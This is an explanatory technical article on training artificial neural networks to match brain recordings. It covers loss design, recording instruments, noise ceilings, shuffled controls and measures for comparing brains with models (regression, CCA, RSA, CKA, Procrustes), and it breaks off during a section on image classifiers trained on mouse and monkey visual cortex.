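# Training AI systems on brain recordings: methods, experiments and failures

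## What it means to train a network on brain recordings

Training on brain recordings means using measured neural activity as an extra target for an artificial neural network. A person or an animal looks at pictures, reads a story or moves an arm while an instrument records the brain. Researchers then train a network on the same pictures, words or movements and reward it for responses that match the recording, usually in addition to rewarding it for performing its ordinary task. After training, the network runs without brain recordings.

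The method grew out of a finding in vision research. Networks trained only to name the objects in photographs responded to images somewhat as the visual cortex of monkeys does, and the more accurate networks resembled it more. A system's representation of a stimulus is the pattern of activity with which its neurons or network units respond. In *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network would recognise objects better if training pushed its representations closer to a monkey's. Researchers have since asked the same about speech, language, reasoning and movement. They call the degree of match between a network's representations and the brain's "brain alignment", which is unrelated to alignment with human values.

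### Replacing the teacher

Training a network on brain recordings is a variant of distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs or internal activity of another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used distillation to transfer what a large network had learned to a small one. An image classifier gives a probability to every label, and the probabilities of the wrong labels show which categories it treats as similar. For example, it might give a picture of a BMW a small probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller probability of being a carrot. A student trained on all the probabilities learns these similarities, which the label "BMW" alone does not convey.

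On handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors and a small one made 146. The same small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. After they corrected a single internal offset, it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test, despite having seen none in training.

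A brain lacks most of what makes another network an easy teacher. A network can process any number of inputs with little effort and always gives the same output for the same input. The monkeys behind Federer and colleagues' data saw 270 photographs, for a tenth of a second each, under anaesthesia. Nobody could go back and show those animals the 60,000 small labelled photographs of CIFAR-100, which the network learned to classify. The training therefore used the 270 photographs to compare the network with the brain and CIFAR-100 to teach it classification. The only link between the two tasks was that both adjusted the same connection strengths.

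Recordings also capture only a small part of the brain. Ten sessions with three animals yielded data from 392 neurons in primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision. These are a small fraction of the neurons in V1, and Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* that they responded to only part of the visual field. No neuron corresponds to a particular unit of the network either, so researchers have to choose which layer should imitate which brain area. Federer and colleagues saw gains when they matched an early layer to V1, but accuracy fell below that of an ordinary network when they matched later layers.

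Brain recordings are also noisy, since a neuron responds differently each time the same picture appears. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) simulated the effects of this noise with a "teacher" network in place of the brain. The teacher resisted adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to cause errors, and the researchers trained a "student" network to match its internal activity. On a small synthetic task with few training examples, the student's accuracy under attack rose from 45% to 62%. Training directly on attacked inputs, without the teacher's activity, reached 68%. On photographs, the benefit shrank and eventually vanished as the researchers added noise to the teacher's activity.

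A partial remedy is a digital twin, a network trained to predict the responses of particular recorded neurons. The twin produces smoothed responses, even to new images, but its accuracy depends on the recordings it was trained on.

### The training objective

Most of these experiments minimise some version of one sum:

L = L_task + λ · L_brain

L_task measures how badly the network does its ordinary task; for a classifier, it is higher when the network gives the correct label a lower probability. L_brain, the brain loss, measures how much the recording differs from the network's activity or from a prediction based on that activity. The number λ sets how much L_brain counts relative to L_task. Training changes each connection strength slightly in the direction that lowers L, and a larger λ gives the recording more influence over that direction.

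A network trained with λ close to zero ends up about the same as one trained without brain recordings. A network trained with a very large λ reproduces the recordings, including their noise, and neglects the task. Federer and colleagues found the best accuracy when they kept the weighted brain term at a tenth of the size of the classification term, and accuracy was lower at higher ratios. The gain was similar whether they switched the brain term off after the first 10 of 100 passes through the training images or left it on throughout. Pirlot and colleagues weighted the two terms by λ and 1 − λ, and accuracy rose with λ until it began to drop at λ = 0.75. The two optima can't be compared directly because the brain terms measure different things on different scales.

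When researchers try many values of λ, the best one will look good partly by luck. Kapitonova and Ball (2026), in *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, tried 40 strengths of the brain term, phasing each in gradually during training. For their statistical tests, they therefore chose the strength on one group of 50 training runs and measured the result on another 50.

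### How a recording enters training

The most literal approach adds an output layer to the network and trains the whole network to predict the recorded responses. Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, did this with BERT, an early language model, and recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Their loss had no task term. Continuing to train an already trained model with a brain loss is called brain-tuning. A good fit could come from the added layer alone, so their baseline kept BERT frozen and trained only that layer. The fully trained version predicted activity in language areas better than this baseline and did no worse on standard language tests.

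Federer and colleagues trained a layer of the network to match V1 in the distances between its responses to different stimuli. If V1 responds in nearly the same way to two photographs and the layer responds very differently, the brain loss goes up. This method doesn't require pairing units with neurons. Pirlot and colleagues objected that it forces a whole layer to resemble a few hundred cells and gives unreliable neurons as much weight as reliable ones. They instead aligned a shared subspace by finding combinations of units and combinations of neurons that rise and fall together, which leaves the rest of the layer free. They first passed the units' and neurons' responses through separate small networks to capture nonlinear relationships, but those networks may do some of the matching that the classifier was supposed to learn.

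Recordings can also determine how much each training example counts. *Using human brain activity to guide machine learning* (Fong, Scheirer and Cox, 2017) first trained a classifier only on fMRI scans of one person viewing photographs, to distinguish, for example, pictures with people in them from pictures without. The classifier's confidence on each picture became a weight c, the only number kept from that picture's scan. The image classifier's penalty for getting the picture wrong was then multiplied by 1 + c, so pictures that the brain appeared to recognise easily counted for more.

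Finally, a recording can serve as a reward. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) had users watch a prosthesis act, and used their brain responses to correct and mistaken actions to teach the prosthesis better ones. Kim (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, applied the idea to a robot arm with seven joints that had to reach past obstacles. The feedback sped up learning, but whether the arm also succeeded more often depended on how heavily the feedback was weighted. Such a reward indicates whether an action looked right but contains little information about how the person represents the scene, so this method is the least suited to transferring representations.

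### What the instruments measure

The recording method limits what any of these approaches can transfer.

| Method | What it measures | Resolution | Typical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron electrodes | Electrical spikes of individual cells | One neuron; about a millisecond | Federer and colleagues: 392 monkey neurons, 270 photographs |
| Calcium imaging | Fluorescence that rises when a cell fires | One neuron; a fraction of a second or slower | Mineault and colleagues list a set with 8,000 mouse neurons and 5,100 images |
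| Electrodes on the cortical surface | Summed voltage of the many cells under each contact | Millimetres; milliseconds | Tens to hundreds of contacts, mostly in surgical patients |
| EEG and MEG | Voltage on the scalp (EEG) or magnetic field outside the head (MEG) | Roughly centimetres; milliseconds | Schwartz and colleagues: 306 MEG sensors, eight people, 5,176 words |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen, which follows neural activity | Two to three millimetres; seconds | Schwartz and colleagues: at least 50,000 voxels in each of nine people, same words |

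A voxel is one small volume of the fMRI image, and Mineault and colleagues estimate that it contains tens of thousands of neurons. The blood oxygen signal peaks five to eight seconds after the neurons fire. The readers in Schwartz and colleagues' experiment saw two words a second, so the model received the 20 words before each brain image and had to predict a single blurred response to all of them. For each word, MEG gave 20 time points from 306 sensors, or 6,120 numbers, whose sources in the head could be located only roughly. At two words a second, the entire chapter lasts about 43 minutes, which is a tiny amount of text compared with the books and Wikipedia text on which BERT had trained.

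Recordings of single cells come mostly from animals, and most recordings of healthy people are coarse, which is a problem for anyone who wants to transfer something distinctively human to a network. Mineault and colleagues note that many different models fit fMRI data equally well, so a network trained to match fMRI data can do so in many different ways.

### Noise ceilings and shuffled recordings

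Recordings of the brain's response to the same stimulus differ from one showing to the next, so even a perfect model would score below 100%. The best attainable score is called the noise ceiling. Suppose a neuron's average response has a variance of 4 across pictures, and its response to any one picture also has a variance of 4 across showings. A model that predicted every average exactly would account for 4 out of 8, or half of the variance in single responses. A model that accounts for 40% has therefore captured four fifths of what is possible. Averaging over 20 showings, as Pirlot and colleagues did with their monkey recordings, would cut the noise variance to 0.2 and raise the ceiling to about 95%.

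Researchers often report scores as a fraction of the ceiling, so the result depends on how they estimate the ceiling. If they had estimated it at 40% in this example, the same model would have looked perfect.

The noise ceiling concerns how well a model predicts the brain. To check whether the content of the brain recordings helped the network, researchers usually run a shuffled control, in which they repeat the same training with the recordings assigned to the wrong stimuli. Suppose a neuron fires 30 times a second at a photograph of a dog, 10 times at a bridge and 5 times at a leaf. In the shuffled version, the dog is assigned 5, the bridge 30 and the leaf 10. This keeps the average and spread of the firing rates but removes their connection with dogs. If a network gains as much from the shuffled version, the gain had nothing to do with how the brain sees dogs.

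As a control, Federer and colleagues trained networks on shuffled V1 data, and these did almost as well as networks trained on the real data. When the networks made errors, they still chose the right broad category 22.8% of the time without neural data and 23.9% of the time with it, whether real or shuffled. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the statistics of the neural firing.

Shuffling methods differ in which structure they remove from the recordings. Federer and colleagues permuted the images separately for each neuron, which also breaks up the relations between neurons. Kapitonova and Ball, who worked with arm movements, reassigned whole recordings to different reaches, which kept the time course of each recording intact. A network that outperforms one kind of shuffled control may therefore not outperform the other.

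### Hopes, and a doubt

Mineault and colleagues' roadmap gives the fullest account of the reasons for training networks on brain recordings. They hope, first, that it will make networks more robust. A change to an image too faint for a person to notice can make a network label a chihuahua as a microwave, and human vision does not fail in this way. They also expect that networks with more human-like representations would learn new categories from a handful of examples and cope better with unfamiliar situations.

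Their safety argument adds that a brain recording reflects something of how a person reached a decision, while behaviour shows what they decided. They compare training on recordings to process supervision, in which developers reward a model for the steps of a solution as well as for the answer. They think such training could help most where people cannot easily label or explain what they do, as with moral judgement and social intuition, or where developers are interested in an inner state such as intent.

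The roadmap does not claim that human minds are safe as such; it mentions warfare and bias. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an article in The Transmitter by a roadmap co-author, argues that engineers need not "import brains wholesale" and can copy the useful computations. It also concedes that scientists poorly understand many of the relevant ones. This is a problem for training on brain recordings, because a brain loss rewards matching whatever dominates the recording, whether or not it is useful. According to the roadmap, there was no known clear demonstration as of 2024 that brain data had improved a model in a way that bears directly on safety.

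The basic doubt is whether the recordings add anything. Text, photographs and labels are products of human brains, so a network trained on enormous quantities of them may already have learned what it could get from a few hours of noisy brain scans. Fong and colleagues saw an early hint of this when their brain-derived weights helped a classifier a lot if it used simple hand-designed image features, but much less if it used features from a trained network. They suggested that the trained network's features may already contain some of the same information.

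Mineault and colleagues' partial answer is that the labels in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, are a poor guide to how people divide up the world, since 90 of its 1,000 categories are breeds of dog. But researchers can also fill that gap without a scanner, by asking people which pictures look alike. Mineault and colleagues therefore accept in the roadmap that before anyone collects neural data on a large scale, researchers have to find a use where it beats behavioural data, either because behaviour cannot reveal the information or because recordings provide more of it per dollar.

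Most experiments have not included this harder comparison. Kapitonova and Ball do, using a control that learns from the monkeys' recorded hand movements instead of their neural activity. Most of the vision studies in the roadmap's survey compared their brain-trained networks with ordinary ones and left out networks trained for robustness by other means.

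## Measures for comparing brains and models

To compare a brain with a model, researchers present the same stimuli to both and record the responses in two tables, X for the brain and Y for the model. Each row is a stimulus. The columns of X are neurons or voxels, and the columns of Y are the units of one layer. The tables rarely have the same number of columns, and no column of X corresponds to a particular column of Y, so researchers can't compare them by subtracting one from the other. The common measures handle this mismatch differently and can give very different scores to the same pair of tables.

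Suppose, for example, that four pictures differ in whether they show an animal and whether the background is dark:

| Picture | Two neurons | Two model units |
|---|---|---|
| A: no animal, light background | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B: animal, light background | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| C: no animal, dark background | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| D: animal, dark background | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

On a graph with one axis per neuron, the brain's responses to the pictures form a square, while the model's form a rectangle three times as long as it is wide. An animal and a dark background change the brain's response equally, but an animal changes the model's response three times as much as a dark background does.

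Whether this is a mismatch depends on which changes to a representation one regards as irrelevant. A rotation turns the set of points without changing the distances between them. Uniform scaling multiplies every response by the same number. An invertible linear map can also stretch some directions more than others, as long as another linear map can undo the stretching. Such a map can turn the square into the rectangle, but no combination of rotation and uniform scaling can.

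### Fitting weights: regression and CCA

Linear regression predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the model's units. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, which keeps the fit stable when there are many units. After subtracting each column's mean, a researcher computes:

B = the weights that minimise ‖X − YB‖² + α‖B‖²

R² = 1 − ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

Here ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries in a table, and α sets the strength of the penalty. R² is the share of variance in the brain's responses that the prediction explains. In the example, a weight of 1/3 on the first unit and 1 on the second reproduces both neurons exactly, so R² is 1 without a penalty.

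A perfect fit to so few stimuli is weak evidence, because two weights and a constant can reproduce any responses to pictures A, B and C. Researchers therefore cross-validate by fitting the weights on some stimuli and computing R² on others. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, split their data into five parts and hold out each part in turn. In the example, weights fitted on A, B and C correctly predict (1, 1) for D. If the neurons had responded to D with (0, 0), the fit to A, B and C would have been just as good, but the prediction would have been wrong.

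The ridge penalty makes the score depend on the scale of the model's features. With α = 1 and all four pictures, the penalty shrinks the weight on the first unit from 0.33 to 0.30 and the weight on the second from 1 to 0.50, and R² falls to 0.87. A feature that varies little in the model needs a large weight, so the penalty affects it most.

To correct for noise in the recording, researchers divide the held-out R² by the noise ceiling. If they report correlations, they divide them by the square root of the recording's reliability, which they estimate from repeated showings of the same stimuli. A correlation of 0.6 with a reliability of 0.5 becomes 0.6 / 0.71 = 0.85.

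Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that regression is asymmetric, because R² changes when the predictor and target are swapped. Predicting neurons from model units gives forward predictivity, and predicting units from neurons gives reverse predictivity. Without a regularization penalty, the forward score stays the same under any invertible linear map of the units, but it can change under such a map of the neurons.

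Training requires a differentiable measure, so that one can calculate how a small change in each connection would alter the score. Regression is differentiable, which makes it easy to use as a loss. Schwartz and colleagues trained a regression as an output layer along with BERT. Cloos and colleagues instead solved for the best regression weights at every training step and differentiated through the solution.

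Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) puts weights on both sides. It finds a weighted sum of neurons and a weighted sum of units that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = the largest possible correlation between Xa and Yb

It then finds another pair of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until the smaller table has no directions left. The score is the average of the correlations or of their squares. In the example, the first neuron's responses to the four pictures are 0, 1, 0, 1 and the first unit's are 0, 3, 0, 3. The second neuron and second unit have identical responses. Both correlations are 1, so the score is 1.

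Applying an invertible linear map to either set of responses doesn't change the CCA score, so the score can't distinguish between representations when there are too few stimuli. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved that any measure with this invariance gives the same result for every representation with at least as many linearly independent units as stimuli. With that many units, a weighted sum of their responses can reproduce any pattern across the stimuli. Federer and colleagues recorded 392 neurons but showed only 270 photographs. If the responses to those photographs were linearly independent, plain CCA would give any network layer a perfect score.

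CCA is also sensitive to small perturbations when some directions have very little variance, as *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes. SVCCA, a common variant, therefore discards the components with the least variance before computing correlations. Another variant, PWCCA, gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the original activity. CCA is differentiable, and Pirlot and colleagues used a loss from this family for their shared subspace. But networks train on small batches of stimuli, and each batch must contain more stimuli than the number of dimensions being compared, or the loss will start at its optimum.

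### Comparing relations between stimuli: RSA and CKA

One can avoid matching columns altogether by first comparing the stimuli with one another within each system. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does this with distances. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the resulting table of distances as a summary of which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasises. With n stimuli there are n(n − 1)/2 distances, and the score is the correlation between the brain's list and the model's:

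| Pair | Distance in the brain | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 3 |
| A–C | 1 | 1 |
| A–D | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| B–C | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| B–D | 1 | 1 |
| C–D | 1 | 3 |

The average distance is 1.138 in the brain and 2.387 in the model. The products of the paired deviations from these averages sum to 0.642, and the squared deviations sum to 0.229 for the brain and 5.801 for the model. The correlation is therefore 0.642 / √(0.229 × 5.801) ≈ 0.56. It is well below 1 mainly because the A–B and A–C distances are equal in the brain, while one is three times the other in the model.

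The term "RSA" covers several procedures. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, separates the function that compares the stimuli within a system from the one that compares the two resulting lists, and researchers vary both. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) compares the lists with Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. This would raise the example's score from 0.56 to 0.87, because the pairs of stimuli on the square's diagonals are also the farthest apart in the rectangle. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compares the lists with Pearson's correlation, but measures the distance between two stimuli as 1 minus the correlation of their response patterns. That distance does not reflect how strongly a stimulus drives the whole population. It is also useless with two neurons, because a correlation across two points is always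 either perfect or undefined.

With Euclidean distances, rotation and uniform scaling don't affect RSA, but uneven stretching does. Correlation distance is not exactly invariant to rotation, since rotating the responses changes each pattern's average across units. RSA requires the same stimuli in both systems, but it needs no fitting, and the numbers of neurons and units can differ. RSA works as a training loss with Pearson's correlation, and the brain term used by Federer and colleagues was of this general kind. Spearman's correlation provides no gradient for training because ranks change in jumps.

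Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products in place of distances. The dot product of two stimuli multiplies their responses unit by unit and adds up the results, so it is large when both stimuli drive the same units strongly. The linear version correlates the two tables of dot products, and Kornblith and colleagues showed that one can compute it directly from the columns:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

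Each entry of YᵀX is the sum, over stimuli, of one unit's centred response multiplied by one neuron's. In the example, the centred responses are ±0.5 for both neurons, ±1.5 for the first unit and ±0.5 for the second. The first unit and first neuron give 4 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 3, the second unit and second neuron give 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, and the products for the other two pairs sum to 0. The numerator is therefore 3² + 1² = 10. In the denominator, the neurons contribute √(1² + 1²) = √2 and the units √(9² + 1²) = √82. The result is 10 / (√2 × √82) ≈ 0.78.

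CKA has the same invariances as RSA with Euclidean distances. If we square the distances in the table above, centre each matrix of squared distances by rows and columns, and take the cosine between the two matrices, we get exactly the CKA score of 0.78. The common claim that RSA and CKA are equivalent refers to this centred version of RSA, and ordinary RSA scores can be quite different.

### Shape distances

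Procrustes analysis rotates one set of points onto the other as closely as it can and measures what is left over:

distance = the smallest possible ‖X − YQ‖, where Q is a rotation or reflection

In the example, no rotation improves the fit. The first coordinate of every picture is off by 1 after centring, so the distance is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. This distance depends on overall scale, as *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) explains, but an angular version does not. The cosine of the angle is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two tables' lengths: (3 + 1) / (√2 × √10) ≈ 0.89. The angle is 26.6 degrees. Cloos and colleagues convert it into a score by dividing it by 90 degrees and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0.70.

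If the brain table has more columns than the model table, researchers usually add columns of zeros or reduce both tables to the same number of components. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances* (2023) reformulates the distances so that neither step is necessary. Williams and colleagues prefer this family because the results behave like ordinary distances. They are the same in both directions, and two systems that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. CKA, RSA and CCA scores are symmetric but lack the second property, which matters for sorting many networks into groups. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that, after suitable normalisation, the Procrustes distance limits how much two systems can differ, on average, in what a linear readout recovers from them.

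### Why the verdicts differ

The rectangle contains all the information in the square, but with a different emphasis. Of the measures, only regression and CCA allow weights that correct the emphasis. In a second model, the second unit is silent, so the model responds to animals with (3, 0) and does not register dark backgrounds.

| Measure | Stretched model | Second unit silent | Changes that leave the score the same | Use as a loss |
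|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, no penalty | 1.00 | 0.50 | Any invertible linear map of the units | Yes |
| CCA | 1.00 | 1.00 | Any invertible linear map on either side | Yes, but unstable with few stimuli |
| RSA, Euclidean distances | 0.56 | 0.50 | Rotation, uniform scaling | With Pearson's correlation, not Spearman's |
| Linear CKA | 0.78 | 0.71 | Rotation, uniform scaling | Yes |
| Angular Procrustes score | 0.70 | 0.50 | Rotation, uniform scaling | Yes |

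CCA still gives 1 because it averages over the directions in the smaller system, and the one working unit has a perfect counterpart in the brain. RSA and CKA fall by only 0.06 and 0.07, although the model has lost half of what the brain represents. The regression score falls by half. So a measure that tolerates stretching can be far more sensitive to missing information than one that penalises it.

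A reasonable argument for measures that ignore invertible linear maps is that the next layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums, so it can undo any such map by adjusting its weights, without changing the network's output. Kornblith and colleagues accept this but object that scale matters during training, because networks learn the directions with the largest variance first. They also found that networks with different random starting points develop similar large components, which suggests that the relative sizes of the components are a real property of the representation. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures* (2024) mentions the related objection that batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales units during training, is an invertible linear map yet changes how networks behave. These objections seem strong for experiments that use brain recordings to change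 how a network learns.

### Choices that move the scores

A network has many layers, and researchers usually report the one that best matches the brain. With more layers to choose from, the best score rises by chance alone. *Only Brains Align with Brains* guards against this by choosing a layer for each brain region on training data, averaged over subjects, and then scoring that layer on test data.

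Selecting voxels can create a spurious match between a model and the brain. If a researcher compares a model's predictions with 50,000 voxels of pure noise over 100 stimuli and keeps the 1% that fit best, those 500 voxels will correlate with the predictions at about 0.27 on average. Choosing voxels by how consistently they respond to repeated stimuli avoids this problem because the choice doesn't depend on the model, but it limits the result to the parts of the brain that the scanner measures well.

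Scores also depend on the brain region, and changing the measure can affect some regions more than others. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) scored the same fMRI data with RSA and CKA, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.91 across patches of cortex. But CKA raised the score of a region at the side of the visual cortex relative to the early visual areas, which the paper attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components. fMRI also blurs neighbouring regions together, which makes them look alike when they are compared within one person. For that reason, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared regions only across people.

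A set of stimuli can completely hide a difference between a brain and a model. If the pictures in the example all had light backgrounds and varied only in how clearly they showed an animal, the model's responses would be exactly three times the brain's. RSA, CKA and the angular Procrustes score are unaffected by uniform scaling, so all three would be 1.

Several measures also overstate similarity when there are few stimuli relative to the number of neurons or units. For two unrelated tables of random numbers with 1,000 columns (neurons or units) each, the expected CKA is about 0.91 with 100 rows (stimuli) and about 0.09 with 10,000. An unbiased estimator, which the two-route study used, brings the expected value close to zero. Procrustes distances are too small when there are few stimuli. When Williams and colleagues compared convolutional layers of two networks, the rotation-invariant distance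 was still growing at 10,000 images. Few single-neuron recordings use close to that many images. Wu and colleagues left CCA out of their brain analysis because having so many voxels relative to their 1,000 images inflated its scores.

There is no general threshold for a good similarity score. Cloos and colleagues looked for the score at which artificial data carried nearly as much information about the task as a monkey recording did. An angular Procrustes score of about 0.5 was enough for one recording, but another required more than 0.8.

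### Which measures agree, and which separate models

The measures give conflicting results in practice as well as in small examples. Cloos and colleagues compared recurrent networks with recordings from two areas of monkey frontal cortex. The ranking of the networks depended on the measure, and so did whether the networks were closer to the recordings than altered versions of those recordings were.

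Some of the disagreement between measures is systematic. Wu and colleagues compared 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet, and found that RSA and CKA agreed closely with each other and with soft matching, while the CCA variants agreed with each other but much less with the rest. Soft matching, introduced in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), pairs individual units, so even a rotation lowers the score. It can match one unit to several when the two systems have different numbers of units. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) partly explains why RSA and CKA agree. It proves that, for standardised versions of both measures near a perfect match, each one's shortfall from a perfect score stays within fixed multiples of the other's. For poorer matches, the two can diverge because they discard different information.

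Wu and colleagues also tested how well each measure separates families of models, such as convolutional networks and transformers, trained with or without labels. They used d′, which is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a d′ above 2 indicates strong separation.

| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
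| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Among the measures that fit a mapping, separation declined as the mapping became more flexible. The same broad pattern appeared in fMRI responses from four people when the task was to tell ten visual regions apart. Combining all the measures into one network of similarities raised d′ to 12.42 for the models. Part of that increase probably comes from the method itself, which strengthens links that several measures share and suppresses isolated ones.

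This ranking depends on the assumption that model families should separate. Wu, Saha and colleagues acknowledge in *Measuring the Measures* (2025), a shorter study of the same models, that this assumption is a human intuition and that different families may converge on similar representations. If they do, a low d′ for regression could correctly indicate that the models contain the same information.

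Kornblith and colleagues had earlier run a test with a clearer right answer. They trained ten copies of a convolutional network from different random starting points and used each measure to match every layer in one copy to the corresponding layer in another. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, regression 45.4%, and the versions of CCA between 1.4% and 15.1%. On transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every measure did reasonably well. The gap between measures on convolutional networks may therefore be largely due to those networks' very wide layers, where flexible measures can most easily fit one layer to another. Brain recordings with many voxels and few stimuli create similar conditions.

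### What a loss can transfer

Training with a brain loss changes a network only in ways that improve the chosen measure. For the stretched model in the example, an unpenalised regression loss is already at its minimum, so training would not correct the exaggerated response to animals. An RSA, CKA or Procrustes loss would push the rectangle towards a square. A regression loss is therefore a poor way to teach a network which distinctions matter most to a brain. It is better suited to teaching the network information it lacks, since the model with the silent unit loses half its regression score. Of these losses, only one based on soft matching ties particular units to particular neurons. With a regression loss, the fitted weights can also compensate for much of the mismatch, which is why Schwartz and colleagues included a baseline with a frozen BERT.

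A measure's sensitivity depends on how a recording's variance is distributed across its components. Cloos and colleagues derived what happens when noise replaces one component and leaves the others intact. CKA falls in proportion to the square of that component's variance, while the cosine used in the angular Procrustes score falls in proportion to the variance itself. Suppose a recording has two components with variances of 9 and 1, and noise replaces the weaker one. CKA is still about 0.99 (81/82), while the cosine is 0.90 and the angular Procrustes score is 0.71.

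The same difference appeared when researchers started from random numbers and changed them step by step to raise each score against monkey recordings. With CKA, the strongest component emerged early, but the weaker ones emerged only at very high scores. They emerged much sooner with the angular Procrustes score. A network trained to a moderate CKA score may therefore have learned little more than the dominant pattern in the recording, and may lack weaker components that can carry information the animal needs for its task. Small-sample bias makes this worse, because with a batch of 100 stimuli and 1,000 units and neurons, ordinary CKA may start near 0.9 before the network has learned anything from the brain.

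An improvement in the measure used as the training loss mainly shows that the optimisation worked. A better test applies a different measure to stimuli that were not used in training, but the choice of that measure also matters. When Cloos and colleagues optimised pairs of measures against one monkey recording, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but a high CKA score could occur with a wide range of Procrustes scores. A rise in the Procrustes score after training with CKA would therefore be more informative than a rise in CKA after training with a Procrustes loss, which is almost automatic and adds little evidence.

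## Image classifiers trained on mouse and monkey visual cortex

Image classifiers often fail on pictures that people recognise easily. Grain, blur and fog lower their accuracy, and adversarial attacks can change their answers with alterations too faint to see. Three experiments between 2019 and 2023 reported that matching a network to the visual cortex of mice or monkeys made it more robust, meaning that it stayed more accurate under such changes. Later work has cast doubt on how much of the improvement depended on the brain data.

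### Similarities from mouse V1

In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019), Li, Brendel and colleagues imaged V1 in awake mice while showing them greyscale photographs from ImageNet for half a second each. The mice saw 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times. Mice see less well than monkeys, but genetic tools let researchers record far more of their neurons at once, in this case about 8,000.

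Single responses are too noisy to be good training targets, so the researchers first built a digital twin, a model that predicts each neuron's response to a photograph. The model also received the animal's pupil position, pupil size and running speed, which let it separate the effects of movement from those of the photograph.

The researchers then calculated how similar the predicted responses were for each pair of photographs, giving more weight to neurons whose responses were reliable and well predicted. They used cosine similarity after subtracting the average response. This measure is 1 when two photographs produce the same pattern of activity and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. Similarities from the predictor correlated at 0.73 with those from responses averaged over repeated showings, compared with 0.39 for similarities from single showings.

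The brain loss for a pair of photographs was:

L_brain = [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_mouse)]²

The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so a gap between 0.90 and 0.95 adds about fifty times as much to the loss as a gap between 0.10 and 0.15. S_network was a weighted average of the similarities in five layers. Training also adjusted those weights, which usually ended up concentrated on a single early layer.

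The researchers trained a standard network, ResNet-18, to classify greyscale pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and to match the mouse similarities for the 5,000 photographs. With the strongest random noise added to the test pictures, it classified about 50% of them correctly, against about 20% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Giving the brain loss more weight steadily increased robustness but slightly reduced accuracy on clean pictures. Similarities from the raw recordings did not produce the same benefit.

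The improvement against adversarial attacks was much smaller. For each of 1,000 pictures, Li and colleagues looked for the smallest alteration that made the network err, measured by the largest change to any one pixel. The median was 0.0025 without brain training and 0.0034 with it. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), as is usual, adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary digital picture are 0.0039 apart, so changes smaller than one level could typically still fool the brain-trained network.

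The summary table in the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues lists gains for this experiment of 22.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on the 100-class CIFAR-100, at a noise strength of 0.08. The original text has no figures for that strength, only the gap of roughly 30 points at the strongest noise. All these gains are measured against an ordinary network, so they include any gain that a shuffled control would also show.

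### Predicted responses from monkey V1

Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, trained one network both to classify pictures and to predict the responses of individual neurons. They had recorded 458 V1 neurons in two awake macaques viewing 24,075 greyscale photographs for 120 milliseconds each. They too first fitted a model to predict the neurons' responses, then used it to generate responses to the 100,000 small photographs of Tiny ImageNet, so the network could learn both tasks from the same pictures.

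The two tasks shared the early layers of a VGG-19, another standard network. One branch then classified the picture into one of 200 classes, and the other predicted the neurons' responses. The researchers did not set the balance between the tasks by hand but made it part of the training:

L = L_class / σ_c² + L_neural / (2σ_n²) + log σ_c + log σ_n

A larger σ gives its task less weight. The logarithms penalize a large σ, which prevents training from lowering the loss simply by ignoring both tasks.

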